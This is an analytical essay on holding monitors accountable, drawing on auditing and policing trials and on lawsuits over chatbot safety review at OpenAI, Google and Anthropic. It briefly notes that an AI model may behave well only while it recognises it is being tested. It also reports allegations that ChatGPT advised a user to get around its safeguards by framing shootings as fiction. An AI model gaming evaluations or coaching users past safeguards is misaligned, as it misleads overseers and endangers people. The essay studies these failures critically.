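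People tend to move towards what their audience wants if they know it beforehand, and to defend their decision if they find out about the audience only after making it. A reviewer at a chatbot company probably knows whether her manager is more worried about missed threats or about complaints from wrongly banned users. Making her answer to that manager may change which cases she refers without making her read any of them more carefully. An outside panel whose preferences she could not guess might do more to make her read carefully.

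Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion favours judging monitors by their process, such as whether they read the whole conversation and recorded their reasons, over judging them by outcomes, such as whether the user attacked anyone. Judging by process suits monitors who look for rare harms. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a later review, describes balancing the two as a recurring dilemma for managers and points out blind spots in the research that favours process.

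In three experiments, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that people who were accountable for their process instead of their results were better at judging simple cases, where they could weigh each piece of information separately. The advantage did not extend to complex cases, where the meaning of one piece of information depends on the others. A threat in a chatbot conversation is often complex in this way, because "I'm going to kill him" means something different after three pages of a detective story. Process accountability might therefore help reviewers most with the conversations that are easiest to judge.

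Accountability can also do harm. Hall (2015) cites studies that link it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. It might also make people reject good advice from an algorithm. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note evidence that people penalise algorithms more than humans for errors, and argue that greater accountability draws attention to an adviser's imperfections. If an AI system is usually right, an overseer who overrides it whenever it might be wrong could do worse than one who never checks it.

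### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Commercial auditors, unlike the students and the pilots in simulators, have money at stake in what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court scheme required many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditor's report went to the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

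Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- **Rechecking.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
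- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked some plants that remained under the old system. The results for airborne particles show how auditors had been misreporting. A reading between 75% and 100% of the legal limit was convenient because it made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

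| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, while the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

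Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the new system changed how firms behaved, and the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining it.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The average reduction depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

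Every selected plant got the whole package, so the trial cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, after allowing for existing trends. This suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomly assign the bonuses separately, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. The rechecks served a similar purpose to the secret tests in Rahman's model.

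### Audits and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared monitoring by higher authorities with monitoring by the people a project was supposed to benefit. The trial covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with government money. After each road was finished, engineers dug samples from it to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Olken used these quantities, along with local prices and wages, to estimate each road's actual cost. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

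Before construction began, Olken randomly chose groups of neighbouring villages and told them that government auditors would definitely inspect their projects, when the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors would also read out their findings at a public meeting in each village. Missing spending was about eight percentage points lower in these villages than in the others, where it was 28%. Most of Olken's analyses gave a reduction of about this size, but one gave only 4.8 points for the roads themselves, which could have been due to chance.

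The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits. Villages that had already been audited once, during construction, did no better than villages still waiting for their first audit. The expectation of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

Even in villages that were certain to be audited, almost 20% of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but the problems were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and would rarely have proved theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that audits reduced missing spending to about 6%. Election timing was not randomly assigned, but the result fits the idea that audits work better when someone can punish the wrongdoing they reveal.

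Officials may also have turned to favouritism in hiring, which the auditors did not examine. In villages facing an audit, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, where the average for all households was 30%. Olken leans towards the view that this hiring was a substitute for theft, but acknowledges that officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. If it was a substitute, a monitor that checks only some kinds of misconduct may look more successful than it is.

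To test monitoring by villagers, Olken sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Some invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting when the invitations included them. But missing spending fell by only about two or three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

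The average combines different effects on wages and materials. Invitations alone reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Olken suggests that workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, while nobody had as strong a reason to ask about materials. Similarly, if chatbot users could question a provider's reviewers, they might raise unfair bans more readily than missed threats, because the people in danger usually wouldn't know about the threats.

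The comment forms reduced missing spending only in villages where schools distributed them. Village leaders who handled the forms could give more of them to their supporters. A company that collects complaints about its own monitoring could similarly influence who complains.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that participation by villagers did have a large effect in villages that were not certain to be audited, but no effect in villages that were. They made this comparison after the original results were known, so another trial would need to confirm it. If the finding holds, it supports the argument from role, which assumes that people watch less closely once someone else has the job of watching.

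### Police cameras in Washington

Body cameras give a police department a record of what its officers do. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) describes an experiment in Washington, DC, that randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers, left 1,035 without them, and tracked both groups for at least seven months. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so most officers kept to their assignment.

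The cameras had no detectable effect on police behaviour. Across the city's seven police districts, their estimated effect was an increase of 74 uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a margin of error of about 171. Civilian complaints rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers, with a margin of about 80. Both results are consistent with no change, and Yokum and colleagues consider the trial large enough to have detected small effects. The pattern was the same in each district.

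Other explanations are possible. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, so officers without cameras may have behaved differently because a colleague was recording, but neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones and street cameras may also have left little room for improvement, although the researchers found no effect at night either, when fewer other cameras could film the officers. The figures for force came from officers' own reports, so the cameras could have hidden a real reduction by making them report incidents they would previously have left out.

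The trial randomly varied who wore a camera, but not how often supervisors watched the recordings or what happened to officers who broke the rules. It therefore tested recording more than accountability. If an AI company keeps perfect logs of its reviewers' decisions but nobody compares those decisions with the conversations, the company should not assume that the logs alone will make the reviewers careful. In earlier trials in Britain and the United States, police used more force with cameras at some sites and less at others.

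### Whom people blame when both fail

Holding monitors accountable puts pressure on the right people only if juries, regulators and the public blame the right people. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most of them, one driver controlled the car and another was supposed to monitor and correct the first. Either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame, and in some experiments its causal responsibility, on a 100-point scale.

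When the first driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly steered into the pedestrian, people put most of the blame on the monitor, whether it was human or machine. The result was different when the first driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in. People then blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the difference varied:

| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human |
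|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| Repeat with cars shared by a human and a machine | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between killing five people and killing one | 389 | 3.6 |
| Crash in the form of a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

People did not consistently blame a human monitor more or less than a human driver. They did not seem to blame the monitor more for being the last one who could have prevented the death, or less because someone else was driving.

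In the first experiment, participants blamed a machine less when its partner was human. They gave machines an average of 68 points when a machine filled both roles. A machine that made the same mistake got 57 points if a human was monitoring it, and 53 if it was monitoring a human. Participants seem to have judged that the human's carelessness reduced the machine's blame, although one party's responsibility need not reduce another's.

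Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient with car makers. Their evidence is stronger for the direction of this bias than for its size. The gap was only 2.6 points in the representative sample, about a quarter of the gap in the smaller experiment with the same kind of article. Jurors also hear lawyers and expert witnesses and deliberate together, while these participants read a short description of a case they knew was imaginary.

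Even a small bias could matter if the human had no real chance to help. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports an experiment in which participants put most of the blame on the driver, although they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. A company that adds a powerless human overseer to its AI system could therefore reduce its own share of public blame without making the system safer, and would then have less reason to fix it.

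### Applying the results to AI

The Gujarat and Indonesian trials suggest that monitoring works better when someone independent can check the facts and the result matters to the person being checked. The Washington trial fits this, since a recording does not guarantee that anyone will check it or act on it. But the trials studied different people doing different jobs, and none varied each condition separately. The laboratory studies also indicate that accountability can improve attention, though perhaps less among professionals who are already held accountable for a lot.

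Outside AI evaluators resemble Gujarat's auditors under the old system when the developer chooses them, pays them and controls their access. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund would address the same conflict of interest. This would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified auditing firms, because few organisations may be able to test the most advanced models. Evaluators also have to rely on the developer for access to the model. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator cut off the electricity to about one plant in ten. Without a regulator willing to act, more truthful reports on AI systems might change little.

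Rechecking is easier when there is a physical fact to measure. Engineers could return to a factory chimney within a couple of weeks or dig up part of a road. A second reviewer who rereads a threatening conversation has no instrument to measure what the user intended. If the two reviewers disagree, it is possible that neither made a mistake an employer could fairly punish. Planted conversations have known answers, but only because someone made them up.

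Random checks are also less useful when the failures they look for are rare. The engineers in Gujarat found that about 44% of readings at plants under the old system broke the limits, so even a small sample would expose a dishonest auditor. But suppose a reviewer misses a real threat in one of every 1,000 conversations she closes. A supervisor who rereads 500 of those conversations at random has about a 60% chance of finding no missed threats. Checking the flagged conversations that look most dangerous would find more, but the supervisor would learn less about how carefully the reviewer treats the rest.

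The trials also dealt mainly with people who had a reason to hide what was happening. Gujarat's auditors could have measured the pollution but earned more by inventing readings, and better incentives could change that. An overseer of AI may be honest and still miss the problem, and stricter accountability will not help much if the warning never reaches them. Gaube and colleagues point out that signs of failure in AI systems can be uncertain, change over time or appear only in combined data from many cases. They add that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting an AI system's output quickly.

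Factories and AI systems can both behave better when they know they are being checked. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance under both audit systems, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. For this reason, the engineers did their rechecks unannounced. An AI model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and the evaluator's report would then be honest but misleading.

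An AI provider could test some of these ideas by randomly dividing its reviewers into groups, having outside experts check a sample of one group's decisions, and rewarding another group for accuracy as well. It could plant both threatening and harmless conversations to count each group's missed threats and false alarms.

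## Cases in which a monitor saw, or should have seen, a harm coming

Researchers who run trials can choose how to hold monitors to account and measure what changes. After a real disaster, people must use letters, news reports and court papers to work out what a monitor knew and who could have acted on it. In the following cases, companies have admitted some of the facts and official investigators have established others. The remaining claims are allegations by one side in a lawsuit.

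### Tumbler Ridge before the shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, and wrote that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities.

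Van Rootselaar later used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded 27 other people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

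OpenAI had relaxed its referral criteria by then. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had done so "several months ago", so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the change took effect.

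The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to old cases. If the change came in October, for example, the company had about four months to review accounts it had banned for violence and report this one. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him reassessments were already under way (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

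A referral might not have prevented the shooting. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police would have needed grounds to act. They said after the shooting that officers had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once seized guns there that they later returned. A report from OpenAI might still have changed how officers handled the next visit.

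In April Altman published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". OpenAI's spokesperson would not add to the letter, although the families also had reason to want to know who decided not to alert the police and why.

### What the lawsuits allege

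The mother of a badly wounded 12-year-old girl filed the first lawsuit in March, in British Columbia's Supreme Court. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* quotes her claim that OpenAI "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning". Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court in San Francisco on 29 April, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province sued on 21 September.

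The plaintiffs and OpenAI agree that staff reviewed the account and banned it, but disagree about what the reviewers concluded. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs in the September lawsuits also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. They make this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but cannot yet prove.

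Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. But in the statements Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral. If they did, the case would resemble *Tarasoff*, in which a psychologist tried to have a patient detained and a superior stopped the effort.

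Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from AI examine AI companies' safety systems. Marple left before these events and has no direct knowledge of the decision, but his criticism applies whichever executive made it. A manager responsible for the company's success has reason to avoid a referral because it would reveal how closely the company reads users' conversations, but also has reason to make one because it might prevent a scandal. Nobody outside OpenAI reviewed how the company weighed these motives.

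Other allegations concern ChatGPT's replies. Two articles in *Mother Jones*, the second based on unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say the April lawsuits include claims of negligence, aiding and abetting, and product liability. The last two claims could succeed even if OpenAI had never reviewed the account, because they concern the chatbot's replies rather than OpenAI's silence.

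### OpenAI's defence and the latest ruling

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. In its September motions, it said that the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI was arguing about where to hold a trial, but it also pointed to other people who might have seen the danger. Any failures by those people could affect how much OpenAI has to pay.

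In a later motion, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to tell the police. It denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. A less redacted version of the motion became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, the claim that the company should have warned someone will fail even if executives did overrule their own investigators.

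OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. According to company figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. When updates in autumn 2025 made its replies more cautious, she complained, said she would use another AI system, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

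These figures suggest that ChatGPT often tried to discourage her. They also mean that OpenAI's software found something wrong with her requests more than 1,800 times. Chatbots refuse many harmless requests, so a refusal is weak evidence of danger, but that many from one person would justify a closer look. The published figures do not show how many of the refused requests came from the second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about. If she did move to another AI system, the ban and the refusals may have sent her to a company that knew nothing of her history.

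OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned. The second claim is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where staff had reviewed the account and considered telling the police.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has broader doubts about such lawsuits. In Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), he says the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and asks whether lawsuits are the right way to regulate speech. That objection applies more strongly to claims about ChatGPT's replies than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

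By early December the court had not ruled on whether the cases could go ahead. Its latest ruling, on 3 December, was on whether to keep the conversations quoted in the court papers sealed. OpenAI and Altman wanted them sealed, citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found these reasons insufficient. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She allowed limited redactions, such as instructions for making weapons, and postponed a decision on the complete chat logs.

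The ruling lets outsiders compare OpenAI's description of the conversations with some of the conversations themselves, which they could not do while OpenAI alone chose what to release. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

### A report to the police in Florida

In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, reported a user to the police. The woman, in Bonita Springs, Florida, had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible. The police arrested her, and she faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a serious felony. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary". She apparently did not know that Anthropic's staff could read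 her conversations.

The two companies may have made different choices because their users wrote different things. The Florida user named a target, while public accounts of what OpenAI's staff read in June 2025 mention descriptions of gun violence but no target. Anthropic also made its decision after Tumbler Ridge, when AI companies knew what harm could follow if they didn't report a user. So the cases do not show that Anthropic is generally more willing than OpenAI to call the police.

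They also do not show that Anthropic prevented a shooting, because nobody will learn what the woman would have done if the police had not stepped in. The arrest may have saved lives if she was serious, but it may have ruined her life if she was only venting.

Florida's law covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, so keeping the same words in a paper diary at home would probably not be a crime. The charge may therefore depend on Anthropic's employees being able to read what she typed. If so, monitoring both uncovered the offence and helped make the writing an offence. She can challenge the charge in court, but a criminal trial would examine her conduct, not Anthropic's standard for reporting people.

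Wilkins accepts that companies should try to prevent violence but sees a conflict with privacy. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist had raised a similar concern after Tumbler Ridge. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues for more openness about how companies handle dangerous conversations instead of more reports to the police. OpenAI, which faces lawsuits for doing too little about conversations it read, also faces a proposed class action over the reading itself. The two users who filed it allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

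### Flags without intervention

Two lawsuits concern people who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini formed a romantic relationship with his son Jonathan and encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. Lior notes that Google allegedly never restricted the account, even after Jonathan sent Gemini pictures of knives and a tearful video in which he said he loved the chatbot. Google has said that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

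In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine are suing over his death in April 2025. Their complaint says OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rating 181 of them as more than 50% likely to contain such content and 23 as more than 90% likely. Even if OpenAI had sent only that last group to a person, that person would have had 23 chances to notice him. The complaint says nobody ended the conversations or told his parents.

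OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case* reports that the company told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had other risk factors and had misused the product. OpenAI also claimed protection under Section 230. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT also discouraged him from seeking help. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one reply and discourage the user from confiding in family in another.

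These cases differ from Tumbler Ridge because the complaints do not establish that any employee read the flags. Software can classify a message without anyone at the company understanding that a user is in danger. This lack of understanding may protect the company if the rule requires actual knowledge. It is a weaker defense against the charge that the company should have known, because the company had built a system to find such messages and then, allegedly, did nothing with the results.

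The person at risk was also the user, which changes what a monitor can reasonably do. Pausing a conversation or showing a hotline number does little harm if the alarm is false. Calling the police is riskier, since officers may handle someone in distress badly. Lior suggests letting adults name an emergency contact. After Raine's death, OpenAI introduced parental controls under which it may notify parents if reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact.

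Human review alone would not be enough, because reviewers can overrule a correct automated flag. In another lawsuit, a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that this happened at OpenAI. She says the company deactivated a man's account after its software flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", but a safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She also says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. The police later arrested him over bomb threats and an assault, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

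### The safety driver in Tempe

People who supervise a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to decide what to do, while the reviewers at OpenAI had hours or days. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the automation failed.

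The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

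The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then waited a second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. It had also disabled the car's original emergency braking system while its own software was driving. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for anyone to react.

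Vasquez looked down for about five seconds, then looked up about a second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the crash. It named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause.

It also criticised Uber. Until late 2017 the company had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to monitor the system. It then removed the second person. Cameras inside the cars recorded the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings. The news site The Information later reported that five days before the crash, an Uber manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives to warn that the test cars were often in accidents and that some drivers seemed poorly trained. Uber was therefore also a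 monitor in this case, and like Vasquez, it failed to watch closely.

In 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but gave little explanation. Arizona charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed amount within two weeks of her death, without any court having to decide whether the company's choices were wrong.

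### A jury divides the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* ended differently. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

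Tesla blamed McGee alone, since its instructions told drivers to stay attentive. The plaintiffs agreed that he was careless but argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. The NTSB had warned of this danger in 2017, when it recommended that Tesla restrict where Autopilot would work and improve its checks on whether drivers were paying attention. McGee testified that he had trusted Autopilot too much.

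In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

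The plaintiffs also had trouble getting evidence. Tesla said for years that it did not have important data the car had recorded in the crash, until an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. The company said it had not realised it still had the data. As in Tumbler Ridge, outsiders could not judge the monitored system, or those responsible for it, without records that the company controlled.

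The kind of proceeding explains part of the difference between the two car cases. A jury in a civil trial can divide fault by percentage and make each side pay. A criminal court decides whether a defendant is guilty, and a prosecutor who charges one person does not have to say how much others contributed. To convict Uber, prosecutors would also have had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the Benavides family only had to show that Tesla was more likely than not at fault.

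### Moral crumple zones

Many people think Vasquez became what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

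Elish gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Many accounts of the accident still emphasised human error. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, suddenly had to do so with unreliable instruments.

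One way to decide whether a case fits this description is to compare how much control the person had with how much of the blame they received. The Tempe crash fits partly. Vasquez deserved some blame because she could have watched the road and braked. But she had to stay alert for hours beside a machine that seldom needed her, and experiments with other automated equipment show that people do this badly. Uber chose that arrangement, yet Vasquez is the only one a criminal court punished, so her share of the blame was too large.

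The *Benavides* jury gave the driver, McGee, most of the fault but not all of it. His larger share may be fair, because he took his eyes off the road and pressed the accelerator. Elish's argument is most useful as a reason to ask who designed the operator's job. It does not show how to divide the fault, and companies' critics can misuse it to excuse any careless operator.

The chatbot cases fit less well. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs blame OpenAI and Altman, and present the investigators as having tried to do the right thing. That could change if OpenAI argued that a particular reviewer had made a mistake. The Florida user was not an operator. Her punishment may have been too harsh, but she is not taking the blame for a failure of Anthropic's system.

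As far as the complaints show, no employee in *Gavalas* or *Raine* was close enough to the conversations to take the blame. But OpenAI's argument that Raine misused ChatGPT shifts responsibility towards him, the only person in the conversation. He could choose what to type, but he could not control how the chatbot would answer or what OpenAI would do with 377 flags. If a court accepted misuse as a complete defence, the user would be in much the same position as Elish's operators.

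### The six cases compared

| Case | What was known, and by whom | Who could act | What they did | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI staff had reviewed a user flagged for gun violence | OpenAI; the parties dispute who decided | Banned the account but did not tell the police | The victims; their lawsuits are undecided |
| Florida referral | Anthropic staff had read an alleged plan to attack a sheriff's office | Anthropic and the police | Anthropic reported the user and the police arrested her | The user, who faces a felony charge |
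| *Gavalas* | Google's software raised 38 flags, by the complaint; it is unclear whether anyone read them | Google | Did not restrict the account, by the complaint; Gemini suggested a hotline, by Google's account | Gavalas and his family; Google disputes the claim |
| *Raine* | OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages, by the complaint | OpenAI | Let the conversations continue, by the complaint; ChatGPT urged him to seek help, by OpenAI's account | Raine and his family; OpenAI denies liability |
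| Tempe | The car detected a pedestrian; Uber had recordings of its drivers and an internal warning | Vasquez for a few seconds, Uber for months | Vasquez reacted too late; Uber seldom checked the recordings | Vasquez received probation; Uber settled with the family |
| *Benavides* | McGee knew he wasn't watching the road; Tesla had an official warning about inattentive drivers | McGee for a few seconds, Tesla for about 18 months | McGee reached for his phone; Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads | The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million; McGee had settled |

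Vasquez, who had the least time to act, received the only criminal conviction. She had about five seconds in which she could have saved Herzberg if she had been looking. Uber had months to restore the second operator, and OpenAI had eight months to reconsider a decision that about a dozen employees had debated. The law sets clear duties for someone in a driver's seat, but far fewer for someone who reviews users' conversations or decides how many operators to put in a car.

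Companies controlled most of what the monitors could see and do. Uber decided how many people sat in the car, and the AI companies decided which flags a person would read and who could approve a referral. Investigators who start with the last person who could have prevented the harm will often examine these decisions late or not at all.

### What selected cases cannot show

People died in five of these six cases, and the sixth led to an arrest. They became well known because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often monitors miss real threats or raise false alarms.

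Suppose a provider flags 100,000 accounts a year for violence, and ten of those users will attack someone. If it reports all of them, the police will investigate 99,990 people who would not have hurt anyone. Suppose instead that reviewers report only the 1,000 most worrying users and catch eight of the ten attackers. They will still report 124 harmless people for every attacker. They will also close the cases of two attackers, and any victim's family that sues will be able to show that the company flagged the attacker's account, reviewed it and did nothing. The other 98,998 closed cases, which reviewers judged correctly, will probably never reach a court.

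These numbers are invented, and the real ones could make the reviewers look better or worse. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but that count does not show how many of the referred users were dangerous or how many dangerous users the company did not refer.

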